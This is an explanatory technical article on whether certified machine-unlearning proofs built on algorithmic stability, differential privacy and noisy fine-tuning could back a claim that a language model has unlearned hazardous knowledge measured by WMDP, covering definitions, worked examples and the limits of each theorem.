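# Can algorithmic stability theory certify that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge?

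## What unlearning, stability and hazardous knowledge mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, or so that it no longer has certain knowledge. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. The early motive was mostly privacy. European law lets people ask a company to erase their records, but a model trained on those records may still carry traces of them after the company deletes them from its database.

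AI developers have since taken up the idea for safety. Suppose a company trains a language model on a large part of the internet and finds that it answers questions that would help someone make a biological weapon. The company applies an unlearning method and announces that the model no longer knows the material. A regulator, or the company's own release committee, must decide whether to believe this. Tests cover only the questions and attacks that the testers tried, while a proof could in principle cover the others too. Proofs exist for some kinds of unlearning, and many of them rest on algorithmic stability, the theory of how much a trained model depends on particular pieces of its training data. The question is whether such a proof could support the company's claim.

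Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that it can be hard to remove harmful information after training with existing methods without damaging a model's other abilities. It has experimented instead with data filtering, which removes the information from the training data before training begins.

### Deleting data and removing a capability

The word "unlearning" refers to two different tasks. One is data deletion, which means producing the model that training would have produced without particular data. Suppose a model's training data include one encyclopedia article about Paris, and its author wants it removed. After deletion, the model would still know that Paris is the capital of France, because thousands of other documents mention it, but it might lose a phrase or a date that only this article gave.

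Capability removal would mean making the model ignorant of Paris, whichever documents taught it about the city. Nobody can list all of those documents, and it isn't obvious what ignorance of Paris should include. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) asks whether a model that has forgotten what the capital of France is should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The paper argues for using the word "unlearning" only for data deletion.

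Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, using different names. They call data deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. In their sketch of a definition for unlearning, the developer holds only some of the training examples that show the behaviour, but the resulting model should be indistinguishable from one trained without any such examples. If the developer holds all of them, the two tasks are the same. They admit that in practice nobody may be able to specify the full set of examples.

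The company in the example is making a claim about a capability, meaning what the model can tell people who ask. Few people care whether one particular virology paper affected the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Yet the theorems are mostly about data deletion. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judge privacy to be the most viable use of unlearning because privacy requests, unlike requests to remove hazardous knowledge, name specific records.

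### What a deletion proof states

Let D be the training data, and let the forget set F be the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove. The rest of the data, D∖F, is the retain set. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. The retrained reference, A(D∖F), is the model the developer would get by training from scratch on only the retain set.

Training involves chance: the starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the data arrive. Running A twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. A(D∖F) is therefore a probability distribution over models, and a deletion method U has to match that distribution. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

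Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T].

Under this definition, the unlearned model is exactly as likely to have any given property as a model trained without the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that set trivially meets the definition, but Mercuri and colleagues point out that training a large modern model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Researchers therefore look for cheaper methods, and usually accept a weaker definition.

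The standard weaker notion comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They stated it for a single record; later authors extended it to a whole forget set. Unlearning is (ε,δ)-certified if, for every set T of models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. So for any property at all, the chance that the unlearned model has it can exceed the chance for the retrained reference by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, and the other way round. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. With ε = 1 it is already 2.72. Setting both parameters to zero gives exact unlearning back.

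For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, if retraining has a 2% chance of producing a model that answers a certain question correctly, unlearning has at most about a 2.3% chance of producing one. If retraining instead has a 90% chance of producing a model that answers correctly, and so a 10% chance of producing one that fails, unlearning has at most about an 11% chance of producing one that fails. The guarantee limits differences from retraining in both directions, so if a retrained model would probably still answer the question correctly, the unlearned model probably will too.

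Requiring only that the unlearned weights be close to the retrained ones is not enough, because a small difference can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model with one weight for each training record, where a weight is zero unless its record was in the data. If unlearning shrinks one of these weights almost to zero, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anybody who notices that the weight isn't exactly zero can tell that the record was there.

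Papers also differ on what the unlearned model should be compared with. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) uses a definition from Sekhari and colleagues, which compares it with the output of the same unlearning procedure when that procedure starts from a model trained without F and receives an empty deletion request. A procedure that added overwhelming noise to every model would satisfy this definition, because it would do so to both models being compared. The definition therefore needs a separate accuracy condition, based on how many deletions a method can handle before its error exceeds a set level.

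Mercuri and colleagues propose that every unlearning method come with a "certificate of unlearning", a set of claims that an outside auditor can recompute and check without taking the developer's word.

### Stability, from generalization to deletion

The theory behind these proofs predates unlearning and was developed to study generalization, which is how well a learning algorithm does on new data rather than on its training data, where it tends to look good. One approach is to measure how rich a class of functions the algorithm can choose from. In the 1970s, Rogers, Devroye and Wagner instead studied how much the algorithm's output changes when one training example is removed. Their approach suited the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar stored cases. Its class of functions is too rich for bounds based on richness to help, but removing one stored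 case hardly changes the votes.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this into a general method. Their strongest notion is uniform stability. Write ℓ for the loss, the penalty a model pays for its error on one case. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every record i in it and every possible test case z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β.

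Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when removing any one training record changes the loss on any one case by at most β, and β shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of training records grows.

Stability is linked to generalization because the average gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data equals the average change in loss on a fresh case when that case replaces one of the training records. A replacement is one removal and one addition, each of which changes the loss by at most β, so the total change is at most 2β. If β is 0.001, the training error understates the true error by at most 0.002 on average.

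For deletion, uniform stability is not quite the right tool, because it constrains losses only. Two models can make the same errors while their weights differ in a way that gives a record away, as in the linear model with its telltale weight. Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, use a notion that applies to the distribution of the model itself. It rests on total variation (TV) distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q give to any set of outcomes:

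TV(P, Q) = max over sets T of |P(T) − Q(T)|.

Suppose a training procedure can produce only two models, X and Y. With a certain record in the data, it produces X 60% of the time and Y 40%. Without the record, it produces each 50% of the time. The largest difference in probability is 0.6 − 0.5, so the TV distance is 0.1. Someone who sees the finished model and starts from even odds can guess whether the record was in the data with at most 55% accuracy.

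A training procedure is ρ-TV-stable if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, the TV distance between its output distributions is at most ρ. The toy procedure is 0.1-TV-stable if no such pair gives a larger distance than the pair just described.

Differential privacy, an older guarantee from research on confidential data, compares the same two distributions by their ratio. A procedure is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ one record apart and every set T,

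Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

In the toy case, the ratio for X is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the ratio for Y, taken in the opposite direction, is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The larger ratio determines the guarantee, so if δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 1.25, or about 0.223. If ε = 0 instead, δ must be at least 0.1, which is the TV distance, because TV stability is differential privacy with ε fixed at zero.

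When outcomes are rare, the TV distance can be small even though the probability ratio is large. If X instead appeared 1% of the time with the record and never without it, the TV distance would drop to 0.01, but the ratio would be infinite, and no finite ε would be enough unless δ were at least 0.01. X would occur in only one run out of a hundred with the record, but seeing it would prove that the record was there.

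TV bounds also grow with the number of records removed. Ullah and colleagues note that the output distribution of a ρ-TV-stable procedure can shift by up to ρ for each record that changes, so removing k records gives a bound of kρ. With ρ = 0.01 and 100 records, the bound no longer rules anything out because it reaches 1, the largest possible TV distance.

The formulas for differential privacy and certified unlearning are almost the same, but differential privacy compares training with and without a record, while certified unlearning compares a model after deletion with one that never used the forget set. Guo and colleagues show that differential privacy is enough for certified unlearning. If training is differentially private, a record never had much influence, so a developer can delete it without changing the model. But unlearning doesn't require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour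 classifier keeps its training records in a table, which is far from private, yet removing a record from the table unlearns it exactly. Guo and colleagues also warn that most differentially private models lose a good deal of accuracy.

Stability theorems often assume that the loss, as a function of the model's weights, is convex, Lipschitz and smooth. The loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, so training cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. It is Lipschitz if moving the weights a given distance changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that distance, which limits how much one record can change the weights in a training step. It is smooth if the slope also changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Linear and logistic regression can satisfy all three assumptions. The loss of a neural network,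 such as a language model, is not convex.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

There is no comparable formula for capability, so researchers rely on tests. A public test made of real weapons questions would itself be dangerous, so they usually use a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A consortium of academics and technical consultants built it at a cost of more than $200,000, and some of the lead authors came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity.

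Each question offers four answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues designed the questions as proxies, covering knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the truly hazardous kind, and had experts remove whatever seemed too sensitive. In their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. To check the proxy, they tested two open models on 122 biology questions that the experts had held back as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, at least for those two models and one unlearning method.

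Current models score well on WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open models on the biology part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for recent models on chemistry, but cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats lower WMDP scores after unlearning as only a proxy, which leaves open whether the capability has been removed completely or robustly.

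Some of the questions are also flawed because they can be answered without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a somewhat lower figure, 42%, and adds that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. The same paper tested 172 questions that a small Google model got right however the options were ordered. The model still got 39 of them right every time when the prompt left out the question. O'Brien and colleagues responded by dropping every question that three other language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

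So a model could score 46% on biology without any knowledge of the subject. The flaw also makes low scores harder to interpret. A model that had lost only its biology knowledge could still score above 25% by picking the longest answer, so a score near 25% after unlearning might mean that the method disrupted the model's ability to handle such questions, rather than removing only its biology knowledge.

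The biology corpus that WMDP provides as a forget set shows the large gap between algorithmic stability and unlearning hazardous knowledge. If each of its 24,453 documents counts as one record, the TV bound on removing them all is informative only when ρ is below about 0.00004. Even a perfect deletion would cover only those documents and leave the rest of the training data in place.

### Open and closed weights

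How much a developer has to show depends on who will hold the weights. With closed weights, the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through an interface, so the developer can screen requests and answers and can withdraw the model. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind for unlearning. The developer removes the knowledge before serving the model, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain it. However, some developers let customers change the weights through the same interface by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data).

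Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call the ability of anyone with the weights to modify them at will the defining challenge of this setting, and they report that a few hundred steps of further training can undo existing safeguards. It may be enough for a closed model not to reveal the hazardous knowledge under questioning, but the claim that an open model has unlearned it must still hold after someone trains the model on biology papers with no monitoring. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that testing before a release should examine the effect of removing a model's guardrails, and names reducing dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge as a subject for further research.

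### Three views of what could back the claim

One approach is to prove deletion by showing that the model is statistically close to one that never used the forget set. This approach grew out of the privacy work of Guo, Ullah and others. A second approach is to prove a bound on what the model will output or on how much further training it would take to bring the knowledge back. A third relies on attack tests because, as Barez and colleagues argue, knowledge can be drawn out of a model in many ways, and the credibility of a removal claim depends on the extraction attempts it has withstood.

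## The case for proof: how stable training makes deletion provable

Retraining without the forget set is a perfect deletion, but it takes too much computation to do for every request. Those who favour proof think stability can reduce that computation. If training barely depends on any one record, then the model a developer already has is usually one that retraining could equally well have produced, and the developer has to do substantial computation only in the remaining cases. The proof that deletion has happened relies on the same stability.

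Ullah and colleagues developed this idea from a definition into an algorithm. In their setting, a developer trains on n records and then receives a stream of requests, each to delete or add one record. They require exact unlearning after every request for both the model and everything else the developer saves during training, so a deleted record can't remain in old copies of the weights.

### Two coins

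The central tool is a coupling, which two coins can illustrate. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time and coin B 50% of the time, so the TV distance between them is 0.1. If they are tossed separately, they disagree half the time. But a single random number u between 0 and 1 can determine both tosses, with A heads if u is below 0.6 and B heads if u is below 0.5. Each coin keeps its original odds, but the two now disagree only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. A joint arrangement that preserves each coin's odds is a coupling, and a maximal coupling is one with the lowest possible probability of disagreement, which always equals the TV distance.

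For deletion, coin A stands for training with the record and coin B for training without it. The developer tossed coin A before anyone knew which record would have to go, so the two coins can no longer share a single u. The developer can still start from A's result and adjust it. If A came up tails, the developer leaves it. If A came up heads, the developer leaves it with probability 5/6, the ratio of the two chances of heads (0.5/0.6), and otherwise turns it over. Heads now occur 0.6 × 5/6 = 50% of the time, which is B's rate, and the result changes only 10% of the time. Tails always stay because the ratio for tails is above 1.

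Ullah and colleagues count one retraining when the result changes and none when it doesn't. Under this simplification, any exact method must retrain with probability at least equal to the TV distance, which is why they use that distance to measure stability.

Most deletions therefore leave the model exactly as it was. Someone who questioned the model before and after the request would get the same answers. The deletion would still be exact, because the definition concerns the odds over all possible training runs, and the existing model already fits the odds for training without the record.

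### Checking before retraining

To use this, a developer needs a training method with a small TV distance and a way to do the adjusting with little compute. Ullah and colleagues build both on stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training models. It changes the weights in many small steps and computes each step from a small random set of records called a mini-batch.

Their plain version adds only a log to this. Training takes T steps with b records in each mini-batch, and the developer saves the list of records in every batch along with the weights and gradients. Only the choice of batches is random. A given record has probability b/n of being in any one batch, so its chance of appearing in the run is at most Tb/n. A run in which it never appears could equally have happened without it in the dataset. The training procedure is therefore ρ-TV-stable with ρ = Tb/n.

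When a request to delete a record arrives, the developer searches the log for it. If the record isn't there, the model stays as it is. If the record first appears in batch 40, the developer restores the weights from before step 40 and resumes training without it.

The noisy version also handles records that training did use. It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every step, so that the step the developer took might almost as easily have come from a batch without the record. The check then works as follows:

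1. For each step that used the record, replace it in the log with another record chosen at random, and recompute the gradient. This is cheap, because it means subtracting one record's contribution and adding another's.
2. Compare how likely the actual noisy step was under the new gradient and under the old one, and accept the step with a probability equal to that ratio, as with the 5/6 for the coins.
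3. If every step passes, keep the model.
4. At the first failure, reflect the noisy step about the midpoint between the two gradients, which turns it into a valid step for the new data, and retrain from that point.

This step-by-step coupling isn't maximal, so retraining happens about √T times as often as the TV distance requires. Ullah and colleagues use an accelerated form of gradient descent partly because it needs fewer steps. They leave finding an efficient maximal coupling as an open problem.

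### The theorem and its price

Their main theorem assumes that the loss is convex, smooth with constant L and Lipschitz with constant G, and that the weights stay within a region of diameter D. Then for any ρ of at least 1/n there are training and deletion procedures with three properties. Unlearning is exact after every request. The expected cost of k requests is about ρk retrainings, plus a small cost for each check. And the excess error, meaning the gap between the model's average training loss and the lowest achievable one, is at most, up to constants,

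min{ GD/√(ρn), (L^(1/4) · G · D^(3/2) · √d / (ρn))^(4/5) },

where d is the number of weights. The plain version gives the left-hand bound and the noisy version gives the right-hand one.

The left-hand bound is easy to work through. Set GD to 1. Since the losses of any two permitted models differ by at most GD, an error of 1 is as bad as it gets. For a million records, again up to constants:

| ρ | Error | Retraining | Records drawn during training |
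|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | once per 100 requests | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | once per 10,000 requests | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | once per 1,000,000 requests | 1 |

Retraining a hundred times less often makes the error ten times larger. In the bottom row the model is no better than one that ignores the data, and no better method would help, because Ullah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any ρ-TV-stable algorithm is at least about 1/(ρn). For ρ = 0.01 that lower bound is 0.0001, well below the 0.01 their algorithm achieves, so a better algorithm may be possible. They think it more likely that a better proof would raise the lower bound.

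They argue that this trade-off is often worthwhile. Whatever the training method, learning from only n records leaves an error of about 1/√n on new data. For a million records that is 0.001, so reducing the training error far below 0.001 gains little. For any target error above 0.001, their method beats retraining at every request, at least on average. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) directly follows up on this work and improves these bounds.

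The left-hand bound doesn't depend on d, so it doesn't get worse for models with billions of weights. The noisy version is better only for small models, with the crossover at roughly 1,000 weights when ρ = 0.01. But the plain version uses very little of the data, as the last column of the table shows. In that version Tb = ρn, so with ρ = 0.01 the whole training run draws at most 10,000 of the million records, and a record is easy to delete because it was almost certainly never used in training.

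Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, base their definition of unlearning on a similar idea. They argue that requiring unlearning to match retraining has made efficient algorithms hard to find, because it protects against an unrealistically strong attacker who might know all of the remaining data. Their definition protects only against someone who obtains what the system has stored. A system that stores less therefore has less to protect and can update faster. They give an exact unlearning algorithm for linear classification that stores less by learning from only a selected part of the data.

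### Correcting the weights and hiding what is left

The other route provides a weaker guarantee, (ε,δ)-certified unlearning. The developer moves the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then uses noise to hide the remaining difference.

Guo and colleagues make the correction with a Newton step. The method approximates the loss on the remaining data by a bowl with the same slope and curvature at the current weights, w, then moves the weights to the bottom of the bowl. The new weights are w + H⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the gradient of the deleted record's loss and H, the Hessian, is a table of the remaining loss's curvature for each pair of directions.

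Suppose a model has a single weight w, chosen to minimize the total squared distance to the records 2, 4 and 9. That weight is their average, 5. Deleting the 9 requires the slope of its squared distance at 5, which is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The two remaining records contribute a curvature of 2 each, so H = 4. The corrected weight is 5 − 8/4 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. The step is exact here because squared error is quadratic, and Guo and colleagues need no noise for least-squares regression.

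For logistic regression, the loss is only approximately quadratic, so after the step the loss on the remaining data still has a slight slope, whose direction can reveal information about the deleted record. To hide this, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss before the original training, so that an observer can't tell a small leftover slope from a slightly different random term. This hides only small slopes, so the developer adds up a computable bound on the slope left by each deletion and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds a budget.

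This works well on simple classifiers. For one that told handwritten 3s from 8s, removing a record took 0.04 seconds, while training took 15.6 seconds. Oddly shaped digits, whose details the model had tended to memorize, were the hardest to remove because removing them changed the weights most. In another test, a classifier of scene photographs could handle over 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

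Guo and colleagues also tested a model that judges film reviews, their closest experiment to a language-model setting. They used RoBERTa, an existing language model, without changing it, to turn each review into a list of numbers, then trained a logistic regression on those numbers. Deleting a review took 870 times less computation than retraining. But the certificate covers only the logistic regression. They treated RoBERTa's own training data as public text that nobody will ask to remove, whereas a company worried about biological weapons needs to remove knowledge from the language model itself.

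When the underlying network also learned from private data, one proposal is to train it with differential privacy and apply Newton removal to the last layer. On photographs of house numbers, with ε of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) replaces the Newton step with a few ordinary gradient steps on the remaining data, starting from the old weights. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction. The loss then has a single best setting of the weights, and deleting one record moves it by at most 2G/(μn). With G and μ both 1 and a million records, that bound is 0.000002. The old weights are therefore already close to the new best setting, and each gradient step shrinks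 the remaining distance by a constant factor. If the curvature always lies between 1 and 3, the factor is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2, so ten steps shrink the distance about a thousandfold. The developer then adds Gaussian noise on the scale of the remaining distance and publishes the result.

The developer takes a different risk with each approach. Ullah and colleagues guarantee perfect deletion, but the running time depends on chance. Neel and colleagues fix the running time and accept slightly imperfect deletion.

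In the basic form of their method, Neel and colleagues also have the developer keep a secret copy of the weights without noise as the starting point for the next deletion. The guarantee covers only the published weights. For strongly convex losses, they prove a "perfect" version that extends the guarantee to everything stored but takes somewhat more computation. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, they have useful bounds only with the secret copy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the published weights, so the secret copy matters mainly if the developer's own systems leak.

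### How many records can go

Noise reduces accuracy, and a larger forget set needs more noise. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this tradeoff with a method's deletion capacity, the largest number m of records it can delete, whichever records those are, while keeping the expected error on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. The 0.01 is an arbitrary small constant.

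If a developer relies on differential privacy alone and ignores which records must be deleted, the deletion capacity is about n/√d, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of weights. Sekhari and colleagues raise it to about n/d^(1/4) for convex losses. Ignoring constants, this increases the capacity from 10,000 to 100,000 deletions for a model with 10,000 weights trained on a million records.

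The gain comes from needing less noise. Deleting m of n training records moves the best weights by a distance of order m/n. Differential privacy makes no adjustment for the forget set, so its noise has to mask that whole distance. A Newton step moves the weights most of the way, so the noise only has to mask the remaining error, which is of order (m/n)². With 1,000 deletions out of a million records, that error is about 0.000001, compared with 0.001 for the whole distance.

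At deletion time, the method needs the forget set, the weights and the Hessian, but not the rest of the training data. The developer computes the Hessian once after training and stores it. The paper's title refers to this need to retain information about the records in order to delete them later.

Even with unlimited storage, the capacity would stay below n. Suppose a model uses 100 tosses of a fair coin, 50 of them heads, to estimate how often the coin lands heads. If 30 people whose tosses came up heads ask for deletion, exact deletion leaves 20 heads out of 70, or 29%. That figure is correct for the remaining data but is a poor estimate for the coin. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems this kind of selective deletion limits the capacity to a fixed fraction of n, even for a method that has access to all of the remaining data.

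Later work examines how many deletions convex models can support. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* determines how many differential privacy alone can support. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) removes the dependence on d, with a capacity of at least order n√α when the developer tolerates an error of α. With α = 0.01, that is about a tenth of the records, however many weights the model has. This result applies to forget sets that resemble the rest of the data, and a collection of virology papers doesn't resemble a random sample of the internet.

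### As many weights as records

If we ignore the constant factors that the formulas leave out, these capacities look generous even for very large models, since d^(1/4) is only about 316 for ten billion weights. However, *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that these factors are no longer constant once a model has about as many weights as records.

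Their example is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A single record constrains the weights in only one direction. Moving them in any other direction doesn't change the model's prediction for that record, so only the penalty curves the record's loss there. With n records, each carries 1/n of the penalty. For a penalty strength of 1 and a million records, the curvature of one record's loss is as low as 0.000002. The earlier proofs assume that this curvature stays above a fixed positive number however large n becomes. Sekhari's bound on the error after a Newton step has the cube of the curvature in its denominator, so the bound grows with n if the curvature shrinks like 1/n.

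Pandey and colleagues therefore drop the requirement for each record and ask only that the penalty as a whole be strongly convex. They also change the definition of the certificate. Under their definition, ε-Gaussian certifiability, telling an unlearned model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on ε, both with standard deviation 1. For ε = 0.75, a guesser who starts from even odds is right at most about 65% of the time. The definition allows the certificate to fail for a small fraction of possible datasets, and that fraction shrinks to zero as n grows.

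The change of definition matters because the two definitions call for different noise. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), the earlier work on this case, used a stricter definition that limits probability ratios everywhere. The natural choice for that definition is Laplace noise, whose typical length grows in proportion to the number of weights, while that of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number. For 10,000 weights, the factors are 10,000 and 100. With so much noise, one Newton step wasn't accurate enough to delete even a single record, and the earlier analysis needed at least two. Pandey and colleagues prove that one step followed by Gaussian noise is enough.

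Their simulations are consistent with this. They trained logistic regressions with equal numbers of weights and records, from 500 to 5,000 of each, and measured how far the unlearned model's loss on new data differed from the retrained model's. The difference fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of weights with Gaussian noise, but didn't fall with Laplace noise.

The capacity, however, is far smaller than in the earlier theorems. The proof works only if the number of deletions stays well below n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million records. The simulations suggest that the limit may be closer to n^(1/3), or 100. To delete the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology corpus under the theorem, n would have to be far above 3.6 × 10^17. So the theorem shows that certified deletion is possible when a model has as many weights as records, but only for a small number of records at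 a time and for models with a linear core.

### What a language model breaks

Of the assumptions that neural networks break, convexity is the most serious one to lose. Guo, Neel, Sekhari and Pandey all correct the old weights locally, which works because a convex loss with a suitable penalty has one minimum, and a deletion moves it only slightly. A neural network's loss can have many minima. Without the deleted record, training might have ended at a different minimum, which a small correction to the old weights would not reach. Guo and colleagues list such losses as unsupported and suggest that a proof might have to show that deletions don't push the model out of its local optimum. Pandey and colleagues leave them to future work. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) certify corrections to individual features and labels when the loss is strongly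 convex. They write that similar guarantees cannot be realized for deep neural networks, and offer only experiments there.

The Newton methods are also limited by the size of the Hessian, which has d² entries for a model with d weights. For ten billion weights, the developer would have to store and invert a matrix with 10^20 entries. Gradient methods avoid this problem.

These methods also assume that the developer prepared for deletion in advance. The plain and noisy versions of Ullah's method need a log from the first step of training, Guo's needs a tilted loss, and Sekhari's needs a stored Hessian. A company that discovers hazardous knowledge in a model it trained in the ordinary way may have none of these. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that the finished model and the forget set are not always enough for unlearning, because different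 datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. Suppose the "model" is just the median of its data. The sets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both give 5. After deleting the 9, the median should be 3 for the first set and 4.5 for the second, but a developer who has only the 5 and the 9 can't tell which is right. Radić and colleagues conclude that models built for this kind of deletion may have to retain more about their training data than ordinary training does. That requirement is awkward if the aim is to have less hazardous material in the model.

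A record is also not always the right unit to delete. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's leaked home address that appears in thousands of posts. Deleting the posts one by one is slow and throws away everything else in them.

Ullah's method relies less on convexity than the others do. Exact deletion requires only that the total loss be a sum of losses over records, as it normally is when developers train neural networks. Estimating how often retraining happens also requires the Lipschitz assumption, which a developer can enforce by clipping each gradient to a maximum size. Without convexity, the proof that the resulting model is accurate no longer holds, but a developer can measure accuracy directly.

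The difficulty is the value of ρ. Language-model developers normally want to train on all the data they have collected, and in a single-pass run every record is in the log. Under the plain version, the check then fails at every request, and the developer has to retrain from the step that used the record, which on average means repeating half the run. The noisy version could still pass the check if the noise is large enough to hide a record and small enough to leave a useful model. Researchers can't determine from convex theory whether both are possible in a neural network, so later work turns to experiments with noisy fine-tuning.

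## Proofs extended to neural networks

A developer can do without convexity by adding enough noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) proves (ε,δ)-certified unlearning for any loss function, convex or not. Earlier proofs for non-convex losses still assumed smoothness, and most required the smoothness constant, which is hard to compute for a modern network. The method also puts no conditions on the original training, so a company that finds hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model could apply it without having kept a log or a Hessian.

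### How noise replaces convexity

The method treats all the weights as one vector. If the vector is longer than a limit C0, the developer scales it down to length C0, which is called clipping. The developer then fine-tunes on the retain set for T steps. Each step computes a gradient, clips it to length C1, moves the weights by the learning rate γ times that gradient, and adds an independent draw of Gaussian noise to every weight. Afterwards the developer fine-tunes without clipping or noise until the model works again. This phase can't weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the forget set.

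The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the model trained on all the data and the other from a hypothetical model retrained without the forget set. After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C0 apart. On a convex, smooth loss, small gradient steps never move the runs further apart. On a non-convex loss they can, but two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C1, so each step widens the gap by at most 2γC1. Over T steps, the noise must therefore mask a gap of at most 2C0 + 2γC1T, for any loss.

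Each noisy step hides part of that gap. The privacy loss from hiding a shift grows with the square of its length, so hiding the gap in many small shifts adds much less loss than hiding it in one large shift. If hiding a shift of length 1 adds one unit of loss, hiding a shift of length 0.01 adds 0.0001 units, and hiding a hundred of them adds 0.01 units. After each step, the proof can treat the two runs as slightly closer together, until no gap is left.

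Without weight decay, a common addition that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the required noise is

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C0 + C1γT)² / (ε²T).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight in each step, and ε and δ are the parameters of the guarantee. C0 and C1 are the clipping lengths for the weights and gradients, γ is the learning rate, and T is the number of noisy steps. The logarithm is natural.

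With C0 = C1 = 1, T = 100, γ = 1/T = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, log(1/δ) is about 11.5 and the bracket is 2, so σ² is about 4.1 and σ is about 2 for each weight. The formula doesn't contain the number of weights, d, but the damage depends on it, because independent noise of size σ in d weights has a total length of about σ√d. For 11 million weights, roughly the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, that length is about 6,750 in a single step, while the weights started with a length of at most 1 and the gradient moves them by at most 0.01. For a language model with seven billion weights, it would be about 170,000.

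Taking more and smaller steps doesn't solve this. If γ shrinks as 1/T, each step needs less noise, but the noise variance still adds up to about 414 per weight over the whole run, whatever T is. Second-order methods have the same problem with model size. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the bound on the average distance between the released weights and the best ones includes the term σ²d.

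The certificate stays valid even if the noise ruins the model, because it uses Sekhari's definition, in which the reference model gets the same noise.

### What survives in small networks

The networks in Koloskova's experiments are much smaller. One has about 4,000 weights and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other has about 20,000 and classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was a random 10% of the images, and the experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned network reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs (passes through the data) and 50% after 23 epochs. Retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 epochs to reach the same accuracies.

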